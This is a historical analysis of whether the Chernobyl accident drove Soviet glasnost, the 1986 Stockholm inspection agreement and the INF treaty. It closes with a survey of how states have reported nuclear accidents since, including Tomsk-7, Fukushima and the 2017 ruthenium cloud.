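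CIA analysts judged that glasnost was "only in its infancy" in April 1986, and that Gorbachev exploited the bad publicity from Chernobyl to extend it. Writers in *Pravda* argued that incomplete information had encouraged harmful rumours, and the journalist Fyodor Burlatsky said that the media's early silence had damaged the government's credibility. The CIA quotes a closing speech in which Gorbachev told the party that openness and criticism were its protection against mistakes, whose price "is known to all of us". The analysts thought this referred largely to the Chernobyl cover-up. Gorbachev and his allies were therefore using the accident to argue for openness within twenty months, but their earlier actions show that they already believed in openness before it happened.

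### What was under way before April 1986

A Soviet sociologist cited in McNair's *Glasnost, Perestroika and the Soviet Media* dates the revival of glasnost to a speech Gorbachev gave on 10 December 1984, three months before he became leader. Gorbachev told party workers that "extensive, timely and candid information" was a sign of trust in people, and that glasnost was a way to fight bureaucracy. He launched the glasnost campaign at a Central Committee meeting in April 1985. Goble's account is therefore wrong on one detail, that Gorbachev "eventually" gave the name glasnost to the openness that followed the accident.

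On 13 February 1986 *Pravda* printed readers' letters attacking the special shops and hospitals that served officials. Its editor, Viktor Afanasyev, later called the article "the beginning of glasnost" and said it was meant as an example to other newspapers. Later that month Yegor Ligachev, the party's second most powerful official, criticised *Pravda* for it at the congress. Glasnost therefore already had a programme and had been tested in the press, despite powerful opposition, before the reactor exploded.

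Soviet reporting of accidents had begun to change before Chernobyl. *Split Signals*, a study of Soviet television by the American political scientist Ellen Mickiewicz, quotes a 1983 *Pravda* article that praised broadcasters in Soviet Georgia for getting ahead of rumours. If a train crashed at noon, viewers could hear the head of the railway explain it that evening. Mickiewicz found that Soviet television under Gorbachev was already covering accidents considerably more than before, and that coverage of Chernobyl added to this increase.

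The table lists the main steps in order.

| Date | Step | Connection with the accident |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Gorbachev's speech on glasnost | Earlier |
| April 1985 | The campaign begins | Earlier |
| February 1986 | *Pravda* attacks officials' privileges; the party congress endorses glasnost | Earlier |
| Early 1986 | Vitaly Korotich is offered the editorship of *Ogonyok* | Probably earlier |
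| May 1986 | Daily television coverage of Chernobyl | Direct |
| August 1986 | Yegor Yakovlev becomes editor of *Moscow News* | Possible but unproven |
| December 1986 | Gorbachev ends Andrei Sakharov's exile | Weak |
| January 1987 – November 1988 | Jamming of foreign radio stations ends | Plausible but slow |
| Early 1989 | Newspapers print detailed contamination maps | Direct |
| June 1990 | A press law abolishes censorship | Remote |

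The new editors were probably the most important of these steps in 1986, since they decided each week what to risk printing. The Los Angeles Times' *Editor on Cutting Edge of Glasnost Sees 'Chance for My Generation'* reports that Korotich received the offer to edit *Ogonyok*, a weekly magazine he said he had only ever bought for the crossword, "in early 1986". He went on to print articles about prostitution, police brutality, Soviet soldiers in Afghanistan and above all Stalin. He said he wanted to finish what his generation had begun in the early 1960s, before Leonid Brezhnev cut that period of reform short. According to an article from Columbia University's Harriman Institute, the magazine's patron was Alexander Yakovlev, the party's head of propaganda and one of Gorbachev's closest allies.

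Yegor Yakovlev, who was no relation, took over *Moscow News* in August 1986, four months after the explosion, according to WordDisk's *Yegor Yakovlev*. It had been a propaganda paper for foreigners with a tiny circulation, and The Independent wrote that he made it the symbol of glasnost. Embarrassment over Chernobyl may have weakened resistance to such appointments, but they look much like the offer to Korotich, so they could simply be the same plan continuing.

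Sakharov's release had little to do with the Chernobyl accident. The Soviet government exiled him in 1980 to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. Western governments and scientists campaigned for his release for nearly seven years before Gorbachev telephoned him in December 1986 to say he could return to Moscow.

There is a better case that Chernobyl led the Soviet Union to stop jamming foreign radio, because some Soviet citizens first heard of the accident from foreign stations despite the jamming. The Soviet Union stopped jamming the BBC in January 1987 and the Voice of America that May. But it kept jamming Radio Liberty, which was probably the first station to tell Ukrainians about the accident, until late November 1988. If Chernobyl convinced Soviet leaders that jamming was self-defeating, they were slow to act on it.

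The press law addressed the kind of concealment that Chernobyl had exposed. Mickiewicz describes early discussions in which the law was meant to narrow the definition of a state secret and require officials to give journalists information. It passed only in June 1990, when the country already had a partly elected parliament and the press had long been going beyond the old rules.

The accident did not start glasnost, and most of the steps that followed can be explained without it. To tell whether it sped the policy up, one has to look at how Soviet news changed, because the dates alone are not enough.

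### What viewers and readers got

Mickiewicz describes the first Chernobyl report on *Vremya*, the main evening television news, as a 44-word bulletin that came after several items about the economy on 28 April. The following night, six cheerful economic stories came before the report on the accident. The coverage changed completely after the May Day holiday. From 4 May, reports appeared every day, with pictures of the plant, checks on farm produce and interviews in the streets of Kiev. A deputy prime minister took part in televised press conferences, and on 4 June a half-hour special showed injured firemen in a Moscow hospital.

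The new coverage was not entirely free. At one press conference in early May, officials let only Soviet and other communist correspondents ask questions from the floor. Soviet television showed a happy Kiev family out with a baby in a pushchair, while Polish television reported how serious the radiation was and what to do about it. In late August, by contrast, officials presented the Soviet report on the accident at a two-hour press conference that Mickiewicz calls open and matter-of-fact.

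Mickiewicz concludes that Chernobyl was "probably a watershed" for the Soviet media, because it pushed the new policy further than officials had expected or agreed to. She also warns against exaggerating the momentum or forgetting the habit of secrecy. Her account of how the accident affected Soviet news seems to be the best supported. She followed the broadcasts closely, wrote before anyone knew what would become of the Soviet Union, and noticed that coverage of accidents had already been increasing before Chernobyl.

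Later reporting is consistent with this. The CIA lists accidents that Soviet media covered promptly after April 1986, including two explosions in Ukrainian coal mines and a collision between two passenger trains that killed 40 people. But given the trend, some of this coverage might have happened anyway, and the media were still not open about every subject. The editor of *Ogonyok* said an emergency system had saved a crew of cosmonauts seconds before lift-off. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Challenger-Like Disaster Averted, Soviet Editor Says*, he got permission to publish the story, but the article that appeared in January 1987 had only one vague line about it. By that spring, two journalists were complaining in *Moscow News* that information about Chernobyl itself was becoming harder to get.

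Brett Taylor (2013), in *Glasnost v. Glasnost'*, thinks most of this debate starts from the wrong question. He sorts earlier writers into those who thought Chernobyl exposed glasnost as hollow, those who thought it forced glasnost on the leadership, and those who thought it let Gorbachev push through reforms he had already planned. Taylor argues that they all measured the Soviet press against a Western idea of a free press. Gorbachev's model was Lenin's, in which the press criticised failings when the leaders wanted it to and in order to strengthen socialism. Gorbachev said he favoured glasnost without limits, so long as it was "in the interests of socialism".

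Taylor tests this on *Soviet Life*, the embassy magazine that had advertised Pripyat two months before the explosion. That issue quoted the plant's chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, as saying that the safety systems would shut down the reactor "even if the incredible should happen". Taylor read everything the magazine printed about Chernobyl over the following year. The coverage began in the June issue with the text of Gorbachev's television speech, and Taylor found that later articles kept to the same line. They praised the rescuers, played down the damage, attacked the Western press and treated the accident as an argument for disarmament. The September issue had a twelve-page section on Chernobyl that opened with a timeline of eleven events, of which one mentioned the accident and nine were about Gorbachev's efforts towards disarmament. The magazine did not mention the turbine test until May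 1987, when it blamed the plant's staff, as the Politburo had done in public the previous July.

Taylor therefore counts the coverage as a success for glasnost as Gorbachev meant it. This usefully corrects the idea that Gorbachev set out to create a free press and lost his nerve in April 1986. But the press could fail by this standard only by disobeying, so the standard is rather easy to meet. *Soviet Life* is also a strange sample for this purpose, because it was written for Americans. Taylor chose it partly because the whole run was in English. He replies that the domestic press behaved similarly, and cites his own earlier work and a 1991 study by Young and Launer of *Pravda*, *Izvestia* and *Pravda Ukrainy*. They also found that the coverage turned tragedy into triumph and attacked Western reporting, though they found less about the test ban. Taylor is also too kind to Gorbachev's speech.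 He says that later accounts confirm its facts, but in it Gorbachev claimed that the leaders had informed the public as soon as they had reliable information.

Some Soviet publications went further than *Soviet Life*. In September 1986, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Soviet Newspaper Blasts Chernobyl Heads*, a newspaper connected the disaster with a history of bureaucratic bungling and criticised the choice of an often-flooded riverbank for the plant. In 1987 the magazine *Yunost* serialised a documentary account by Yuri Shcherbak, translated as *Fictionalized Report on First Anniversary of Chernobyl Accident* (1988). Taylor could answer that the leaders had already condemned the nuclear managers, so attacking them was permitted. That is probably right for 1986 and much of 1987. In those years the accident widened the range of things Soviet journalists could criticise, but the party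 still decided what that range included.

### A weapon against the old elite

Zubok portrays Gorbachev as an angry and insecure leader who damaged his authority by saying nothing in public until 14 May, and then looked for people to blame. In June and July he turned on Anatoly Aleksandrov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, and Yefim Slavsky, the head of the weapons ministry. Both were in their eighties and had helped to build the Soviet nuclear programme. Gorbachev said that "servility, bootlicking, cliquishness" and the persecution of people who thought differently dominated the nuclear establishment, and that this was about to end.

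Zubok calls this unfair, because nuclear science was one of the few Soviet fields with world-class achievements. But the government's own commission had faulted the reactor's design and held the weapons ministry partly responsible, which weakens his defence. Gorbachev does seem unfair in attacking the industry for siting nuclear plants close to cities. As Savranskaya notes, he did so as if the Politburo had never approved those decisions.

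The attack led to retirements and expulsions from the party. Aleksandrov retired in October 1986 and Slavsky, by then 88, in November. A third member of the Central Committee, the deputy minister in charge of civil defence, had left that summer, and the party expelled 27 officials over the accident or their neglect of the evacuees. Some of this would have happened soon anyway, since there had been rumours for some time that Aleksandrov would retire.

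Shcherbytsky, a protégé of Brezhnev who opposed glasnost, stayed on as leader of Ukraine until September 1989. The CIA heard that Gorbachev wanted to use Chernobyl against him, and that Shcherbytsky was keeping the cable in which Gorbachev had told him to stay quiet, to protect himself from being forced out. If the story is true, the cover-up protected the official whom a reformer most needed to remove.

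Zubok also argues that Gorbachev concluded from the accident that the whole old system was sick and needed another revolution. In September 1986 Gorbachev said that Russians needed a new Chernobyl every day to wake them up. Remarks like this are better evidence of his thinking than anything he wrote in 2006, and they suggest that the accident made him more impatient. But this one was about effort and sacrifice, not what the public should be told. His complaint about the persecution of dissenting scientists is closer to glasnost, though it concerned only one industry.

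### Anger in Ukraine and Belarus

Marples argues that the accident's greatest effect was on ordinary people, and that it "more or less killed off the Soviet system". In his university's account, the turning point came in 1989, when newspapers printed maps showing contamination across 40 per cent of Belarus and 14 per cent of Ukraine. Panic, anger and protest movements against Moscow followed, which sped up the Soviet collapse two years later.

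The delay of almost three years needs explaining. In December 1987 the CIA found little popular protest in Ukraine and Belarus, which had most of the contaminated land. But workers at a Minsk chemical plant had staged a sit-down strike over compulsory deductions for a Chernobyl aid fund, and a Western newspaper reported that hundreds of people in Kiev had demonstrated on the first anniversary to demand compensation.

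The Baltic republics had seen more protest than Ukraine, although they were further from the plant. In June 1986 about 300 Estonian conscripts stopped work in the contaminated zone when the army extended their tour from two months to six, and people demonstrated in Tallinn to support them. Lithuanians demonstrated against another reactor like Chernobyl's. Estonians and Latvians objected to the arrival of evacuees, whom they saw as part of a plan to dilute their nations. Much of this information comes from émigrés and travellers, so some details may be wrong, but the contrast with Ukraine is probably real. Environmental issues had set off anti-Russian demonstrations in the Baltic before the accident, and Chernobyl gave people who were already organised another grievance.

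In Ukraine and Belarus, scientists and writers were the first to succeed against the powerful nuclear industry. In April 1987, about 60 members of Ukraine's Academy of Sciences petitioned against finishing two more reactors at Chernobyl. A national weekly was about to print the petition when Moscow shelved the project. Valery Legasov, the scientist who had presented the Soviet account in Vienna, said later that year that public pressure had also stopped nuclear plants at Minsk and Odessa. These campaigns were not yet demands for independence, and they built on worries that predated the accident. A week before the explosion, the Ukrainian academy's president had publicly asked for a review of where reactors were being built.

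Mass politics came after the press had opened up. Shcherbak, the writer whose account *Yunost* had printed, went on to lead a Ukrainian green movement. In 1989 Grigory Lepin, a clean-up worker, tried to set up an independent Soviet-wide organisation of clean-up workers, and the Kiev party committee reported to Moscow on his aims and his three party reprimands. The same year *Moscow News* published a round table under the headline "The Big Lie". According to Time, the participants accused officials of hiding most of the radiation and of knowing that the reactor's design was unsafe. One of their charges, that the release was at least 20 times the official figure, has not held up. But a deputy chairman of the new parliament's ecology committee called for an investigation, which no Soviet legislator could have done in 1986.

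So in Ukraine and Belarus, glasnost did more to make Chernobyl a political issue than Chernobyl did to bring about glasnost. People had been living on contaminated land since 1986, but they could not organise around the contamination until they could read about it and meet legally. Once they could, few subjects discredited Moscow so thoroughly, because the maps showed both the danger and how long officials had hidden it. According to Goble, once Soviet media had admitted that they had not told the truth about Chernobyl, citizens and journalists began to ask what else was untrue.

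Marples's phrase about killing off the system is still an overstatement. It is easier to defend the claim that Chernobyl sped up a collapse that also had other causes. The Baltic movements wanted to undo the annexation of 1940. The Soviet economy was failing, and Ukrainians voted for independence in December 1991, after the attempted coup in Moscow that August had shattered central authority.

### If the reactor had not exploded

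Glasnost would very probably have gone ahead without Chernobyl. McNair lists pressures on the party unrelated to reactors. Foreign radio, imported video cassettes and underground publications were breaking its monopoly on information, and it could hardly build a computerised economy while denying its citizens access to photocopiers. Gorbachev also seems to have been sincere about openness. The historian Kate Brown, quoted in Hot Air's *Did Chernobyl cause the Soviet Union to collapse?* (2013), thinks he really did imagine an honest discussion of the country's problems in newspapers and workplaces. The article adds that he probably expected it to come gradually.

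An earlier scandal suggests that glasnost depended heavily on Gorbachev. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. CIA analysts noted that the government responded much as it later did in April 1986, with a news blackout, a grudging admission under foreign pressure and finally a propaganda campaign against the West. *The Final Days* (1998), a study of Soviet print media between 1983 and 1991, also treats the two events together as critical incidents. But in 1983 foreign embarrassment alone did not lead Yuri Andropov, who was then in power, to adopt a new policy of openness.

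The comparison is imperfect because the dead of 1983 were mostly foreigners, and no Soviet family had to wonder whether its milk was safe. Chernobyl affected millions of Soviet citizens for years, so any leader would have found it harder to move on from. Still, a leader like Andropov might well have responded to citizens' questions with more arrests, and in 1986 the KGB was already confiscating radiation meters in Kiev.

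Without the accident, *Ogonyok* would probably have printed much the same articles about Stalin and Afghanistan. Soviet television would still have improved its coverage of train crashes and mine explosions, perhaps a year or two later. The largest difference would have been in nuclear power, which the weapons ministry had kept closed for decades and where no reformer had yet tried to intervene. The reactor-building programme would have continued, and its critics in Kiev and Minsk would have had only forecasts to support their case.

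## Did the accident change Soviet policy on arms inspection?

On 21 September 1986, five days before the IAEA's members adopted the two accident conventions, Soviet negotiators in Stockholm agreed to let foreign inspectors check military activities on Soviet territory. Soviet governments had refused such inspections for decades. The agreement came within five months of Chernobyl, but any link to the accident must be indirect, because the agreement dealt with troops and tanks.

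### What Moscow accepted in Stockholm

The United States, Canada and almost every country in Europe had been negotiating in Stockholm since January 1984. They wanted governments to tell one another about military exercises, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for preparations to attack. The Helsinki accords of 1975 already had rules on this, but they were weak. Robert Barry, the chief American negotiator, compared the Stockholm agreement with the Helsinki rules when he testified to the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a US commission of legislators and officials. The hearing was published as *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986).

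| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Politically binding, but not a treaty |
| Exercises to announce | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 km wide | Everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | At the host's choice | Required from 17,000 troops |
| Inspection on demand | None | Up to three a year in each country |

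Mandatory inspection was the breakthrough. The OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) allowed any state that doubted another's compliance with the agreement to demand an inspection. The other state could dispute the reasons but could not delay the inspection by doing so. It had to reply within 24 hours and let up to four inspectors into the country within 36. They then had 48 hours to inspect from the ground, the air or both, using their own maps, cameras and binoculars. Their government had to send its report to all 35 participating states.

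Moscow kept some protection from inspection. The country under inspection could close off defence installations, ships, aircraft and military vehicles. NATO wanted inspectors to fly in aircraft from neutral countries, but the Soviet side insisted on using the inspected country's aircraft. It also refused to say which divisions were taking part in an exercise, information that Western governments had routinely announced since 1975.

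This was still far from earlier Soviet positions. According to *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), Moscow rejected an American demand in 1963 for up to five inspections a year at the sites of suspicious tremors, so that year's test ban treaty left out underground explosions. In 1981, during the crisis in Poland, the Soviet army held an unannounced exercise with 100,000 troops, and Moscow claimed that it had taken place outside the 250-kilometre strip. Barry recalled that Soviet diplomats at Stockholm had said they would never agree to inspection.

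### Reactor accidents and nuclear war

One remark by Gorbachev seems to connect the accident with disarmament. His foreign policy assistant, Anatoly Chernyaev, recorded him in notes taken at the time as saying that after one or two accidents like Chernobyl "we would get it worse than from a total nuclear war" (Chernyaev 1986, *CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 5, 1986*). Savranskaya thinks the remark shows Gorbachev considering how Chernobyl related to the threat from nuclear weapons.

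The rest of Chernyaev's notes suggest a narrower meaning. Gorbachev had just said that nothing like this must ever happen again, and went on to the costs of 1.8 billion roubles in lost production and about two billion more at the site. He demanded that ministers take responsibility for the clean-up. He also wanted the leaders of the other socialist countries to hear the truth, and "not what our newspapers have written so far". The notes contain nothing about arms control or inspectors.

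Zubok argues in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that Chernobyl led the Soviet leaders to see disarmament as a moral duty for the first time, and that Gorbachev resolved immediately afterwards to achieve a breakthrough in arms control. In this account, the first result was the Stockholm agreement. Zubok quotes the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who later said that the accident "tore the blindfold from our eyes". When Richard Nixon, the former American president, visited Moscow, Gorbachev tried out a new argument on him. Gorbachev said that the weaker side in an arms race could explode its nuclear weapons on its own territory, which would be suicide for that country and, as radiation drifted across borders, a slow death for its enemy.

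This is good evidence that Chernobyl made nuclear war more vivid to Gorbachev. It is weaker evidence that the accident changed Soviet policy at Stockholm, because Zubok shows only that one event followed the other. He also finds the first public signs of Gorbachev's rethinking in a speech of February 1986, two months before the explosion. If the accident had convinced Gorbachev that inspection was valuable in itself, reactors would have been the obvious place to start, but none of the four proposals in his television speech of 14 May included compulsory inspection of nuclear plants.

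NATO had demanded inspection at Stockholm well before the accident, and the Americans would not sign without it. Soviet silence in April damaged Moscow's credibility and gave Western governments more reason to reject any promise they could not check, but the accident could hardly have made their demand for inspection firmer. It is plausible, though hard to document, that Chernobyl made Gorbachev more eager to show foreigners that his government could be open.

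### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

On 28 May 1986, a month after the explosion, the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, to let American scientists monitor the main Soviet nuclear test site. According to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1986), each side would have three seismic stations around the other's main site, to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The American stations would be within 125 miles of the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. One American scientist, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*, strongly suspected that Soviet motives were not purely scientific.

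Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who signed for the Academy, had just returned from Chernobyl, where he had received a large dose of radiation, partly from hovering over the reactor in a helicopter. But the accident may not have changed his mind about secrecy. Von Hippel and colleagues report that he told von Hippel before the accident, at a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985, that Moscow would let a foreign group place seismometers around Semipalatinsk. Von Hippel and Cochran helped to arrange the project and were writing a tribute to Velikhov almost forty years later, so they may flatter him. Still, Gorbachev had a clear reason to make such an offer that autumn, because he had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and wanted Washington to do the same.

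The plan met strong opposition in the Politburo, and the accident may have helped it through. The party leadership approved it on 9 July, six days after the angry session on the causes of Chernobyl. The CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) relied on a memorandum from six officials, including the defence minister and Slavsky and Aleksandrov, the two elderly heads of the nuclear establishment whom Gorbachev was then attacking over Chernobyl. Those two may have been in no position to resist, but the resolution contains no evidence of this.

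The Soviet leaders wanted publicity, and ordered an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the seismic stations. The Americans were taking measurements in July, and on 8 August a congressman displayed their first seismogram in the House of Representatives, which then voted for a one-year halt to most American tests if the Soviet halt continued. Moscow gained a good deal from this at little risk, since the instruments would have no Soviet explosions to record while its halt lasted.

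### What was under way before the accident

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev publicly proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. The plan had three stages, according to the research site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026). In the first, the two superpowers would stop testing, halve their long-range arsenals to no more than 6,000 warheads each, and remove all their medium-range missiles from Europe. Gorbachev offered on-site inspection of the destruction of weapons and said he was ready to agree on any further checks.

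Gorbachev had accepted inspection in principle three months before the explosion, but that doesn't settle whether the accident changed Soviet policy, because the offer carried little risk. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, by Savranskaya and Blanton, traces the plan that included it to the Soviet General Staff, where Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and a few experts had worked on it since the spring of 1985. According to Gorbachev's spokesman, the drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than they did. He may also have seen that generals who had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons would find it awkward to oppose smaller cuts.

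The January offer also changed little in Stockholm at first, because Soviet diplomats argued that it covered only agreements to reduce weapons and that inspection was not "appropriate" for rules about exercises. Moscow did not signal that it would accept inspectors until late summer. Chernobyl is a possible explanation for the change between January and September, since the accident happened in the middle of that period.

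Other explanations fit better. The conference had to end on 19 September (the delegates stopped the clock that day and finished two days later), so Moscow had to accept inspection by then or leave without an agreement. In written answers to questions from a hearing in March 1986, Barry predicted that Moscow would give way. The answers are undated and may have been written after the accident, but his reasoning did not depend on it. He thought Moscow wanted the conference to continue as a forum on European security and needed an agreement for that. Barry later said that his threats to walk away had become more believable after the United States blocked the final document of a related meeting in Bern that spring. In his testimony on 1 October, he gave much of the credit to NATO's unity and did not mention Chernobyl.

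Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, examines the decision from the Soviet side and concludes that Chernobyl was "not the decisive impetus". Hotta credits Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and the Soviet negotiator in Stockholm, who overcame opposition from the military and the KGB. Shevardnadze, who had no diplomatic experience when he became foreign minister in 1985, listened to his staff more than his predecessor had and gave negotiators more freedom. This explains how the Soviet position could change so late, after months in which Gorbachev's speeches went much further than his diplomacy. Chernobyl could still have had a smaller influence.

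### Did anyone connect the two at the time?

When the talks ended, the Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, explained the concession by telling reporters that Gorbachev had promised more openness and that the inspection agreement was "a real step" (Los Angeles Times, *Europe Security Pact Approved*). This openness was a general policy that began before the accident.

Gorbachev and Shevardnadze both connected Chernobyl with nuclear weapons. Gorbachev did so in his television speech of 14 May, when he extended the moratorium on nuclear tests. In a 2006 essay, he wrote that Chernobyl "opened my eyes like nothing else", and that a single SS-18 missile could contain a hundred Chernobyls. But in these statements they were describing how terrible the weapons were, and they did not cite the accident as a reason to let foreigners inspect Soviet forces. A statement giving that reason may still exist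 in the archives of the General Staff, which remain closed to historians.

Savranskaya and Blanton do not mention Chernobyl in their account of Soviet arms policy from the January proposal to the end of 1987. This omission is also significant, because they draw on interviews, party papers and the memoirs of Akhromeyev, Shevardnadze and other participants, and Savranskaya edited the Chernobyl documents.

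### The 1987 missile treaty

In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors from each country checked the other's compliance on site, under much stricter rules than those agreed in Stockholm. In March 1987 Moscow had proposed inspections at any time and in any place, which was more than the Americans would accept.

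Zubok says the Stockholm inspections later proved essential to carrying out this treaty. Chernobyl would then have contributed to it indirectly, but only to the extent that the accident helped bring about the Stockholm agreement. The more direct causes are well documented. The first stage of the January 1986 plan already included removing medium-range missiles from Europe. At the Reykjavik summit that October, Gorbachev would agree to this only as part of a package that also limited Reagan's planned missile defences. He dropped that condition in February 1987, after his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that the Soviet Union had to sign a separate missile treaty soon if it wanted a larger one while Reagan was in office.

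An embarrassment in May 1987 had a clearer effect than Chernobyl. Mathias Rust, a young West German, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the scandal to replace his defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, who had called one of the concessions on missiles a "state crime". Chernobyl speeded up the departure of leading figures in the nuclear industry, but it did not remove the opponents of inspection in this way, and the heads of the General Staff and the KGB kept their posts.

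Some officials kept hiding facts even as they accepted inspectors. The concession that angered Sokolov was about the Oka missile, which the Soviet army had tested only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit. In October 1987, officials preparing data for the treaty noted that the Oka could fly up to 600 kilometres and recommended not telling the Americans.

Chernobyl explains only a small part of why the missile treaty came about. It probably made Gorbachev more impatient for an agreement, and it gave him a powerful example to use in arguing for one. Without the accident, he would still have had an economy that he thought could not stand another round of the arms race, and an American president who also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. He would also have faced the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which he called "a gun pressed to our temple".

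## Have states reported nuclear accidents since 1986?

Unlike the 1987 missile treaty, which let inspectors check what each side declared, the Notification Convention has no inspectors and depends on governments to report their own accidents. Japan reported its 2011 accident within hours. Russia disclosed an explosion in 1993 that it probably had no duty to report, but it gave a partial and shifting account of another in 2019 and has never accepted that it was the source of a radioactive cloud that spread over most of Europe in 2017.

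### Members and the reporting system

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties to the treaty, including four international organisations. Kyrgyzstan joined in autumn 2025. Every country that runs a nuclear power station is a party. North Korea is not a party because it never ratified the treaty, though it signed in September 1986 and promised to apply it provisionally, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

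Many governments joined on terms that make the treaty hard to enforce. Russia, China, India, France, Iran, Israel and Pakistan opted out of both arbitration and the International Court of Justice. A neighbour that suspects Russia of hiding an accident therefore cannot take it to court under this treaty. Italy and Saudi Arabia complained in their declarations that the duty to report is too narrow and should cover every accident, even one that affects only the reporting country's own territory.

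When a plant reports an emergency, the country's contact point posts a message on a secure IAEA website called USIE, where other governments can read it within seconds. The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre, set up in 2005, runs the website. The Centre has 29 permanent staff and more than 200 others on standby, according to the IAEA's *From Preparedness to Resilience*. USIE replaced two older systems in June 2011, during the response to Fukushima, as World Nuclear News reported in *New IAEA system to streamline communications*.

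A strong earthquake hit Japan on 1 January 2024. Just over an hour later, Japan reported through the system that the earthquake might have affected six nuclear power plants, and by midday it had confirmed that all of them were operating normally. Japan had no duty to send either message, because nothing had leaked. The IAEA requires reports only of emergencies that could affect other countries, but encourages governments to report smaller events that might worry the public. Its systems have users in 173 member states, about forty more than have joined the convention.

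In December 1987, European Community governments went further and agreed to notify one another whenever they took widespread measures to protect their people from radiation. The drafters in Vienna had rejected a similar rule the year before.

### Tomsk-7, 1993

At 12.58 p.m. on 6 April 1993, a tank of uranium solution exploded at a plutonium plant in Tomsk-7, a closed city in Siberia, after the solution reacted with concentrated nitric acid. Vakulovski, Shershakov and colleagues (1994), in *Analysis and Prognosis of Radiation Exposure Following the Accident at the Siberian Chemical Combine*, mapped the fallout for the Russian weather service. They found 530 to 590 curies spread over about 100 square kilometres outside the plant, mostly forest. The one village in its path had 20 inhabitants. The highest external dose there was 100 millirem a year, less than most people receive from natural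 sources.

Monitoring stations in Scandinavia and western Europe detected nothing unusual after this accident, and Vakulovski and colleagues conclude that the wind carried no radioactive material out of Russia. The convention therefore probably did not apply, although nobody could have been sure of that in the first hours.

Russian officials announced the explosion anyway. The plant's director said the city's radio station had broadcast the news within an hour. The next day a spokesman for the nuclear energy ministry called it the worst accident since Chernobyl, but "an accident without danger", according to the Roanoke Times' *Radioactivity from Explosion Downplayed* (1993). He expected it to rate 3 on the IAEA's seven-point scale, on which Chernobyl rates 7.

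Much of what the ministry said next was wrong. It first claimed that the explosion had contaminated only 1,000 square metres, then raised the figure to 120 square kilometres within a week (Womack, 1993, *Russia revises scale of Tomsk damage*). It told Finland's radiation safety centre that the tank had contained uranium and not plutonium. According to the plant's own figures, the tank had held 19.3 curies of plutonium-239, or about 300 grams, and laboratories found traces of it in the snow. The weather service, which had to track the cloud, did not hear of the explosion for almost six hours.

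These errors came to light quickly because the ministry could not control the information. The day after the explosion, a government emergencies committee had published a figure of 200 square kilometres. The president's adviser on ecology told reporters that firefighters had received higher doses than the ministry admitted. About ten days after the accident, IAEA experts confirmed the Russian finding that radiation near the site was acceptable, according to The Independent's *Tomsk all-clear*. Russia in 1993 had a free press and government agencies that contradicted one another in public, which explains its openness better than the convention does.

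### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down over the following days. They released roughly a tenth as much radioactivity as Chernobyl, and most of it blew out over the Pacific.

Liberatore recounts in *Learning from Chornobyl* that the prime minister declared a nuclear emergency and ordered an evacuation the same day. The IAEA's emergency centre first heard about the earthquake from the agency's own seismic safety centre. By that evening in Japan, the Japanese authorities had told the emergency centre about the emergency at the plant. The main releases began the next day. Japan had therefore reported an accident likely to release radioactive material, as article 2 requires, before foreign instruments could have detected anything.

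Japan was slower with the details. Within days Yukiya Amano, the Japanese head of the IAEA, publicly asked his government for faster and fuller information. Japan did not give the accident the top rating of 7 until 12 April. The science ministry passed its forecasts of the plume to American forces on 14 March, nine days before it published them. In April, South Korea complained that nobody had warned it before the plant began pumping contaminated water into the sea. The plant's owner admitted in 2016 that its president had told staff to avoid the phrase "core meltdown".

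Still, Japan's main failures came before the accident. Cavoski (2013), a legal study of Japan's responsibility, concentrates on the separate treaty on reactor safety. Fukushima is also weak evidence about secretive governments, because Japan is a democracy and television had already shown the tsunami to the world.

### The ruthenium cloud, 2017

On 2 October 2017, a laboratory in Milan told the Ring of Five, an informal network of European monitoring laboratories, that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air. Ruthenium-106 is a radioactive product of nuclear fission. Other laboratories soon found it too, and within about two weeks the IAEA had asked governments to share their measurements and say whether they knew of a source, but none reported an accident.

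The ruthenium was almost free of other radioactive substances, which ruled out a reactor accident, because a damaged reactor releases a mixture. Masson and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, combined more than a thousand measurements with wind calculations and concluded that the release happened in the southern Urals, in Russia, in late September. They estimated it at about 250 terabecquerels (6,800 curies), around twelve times the fallout mapped at Tomsk-7. The ruthenium came from fuel that had left a reactor only about two years earlier, and it had probably escaped at a late stage of reprocessing.

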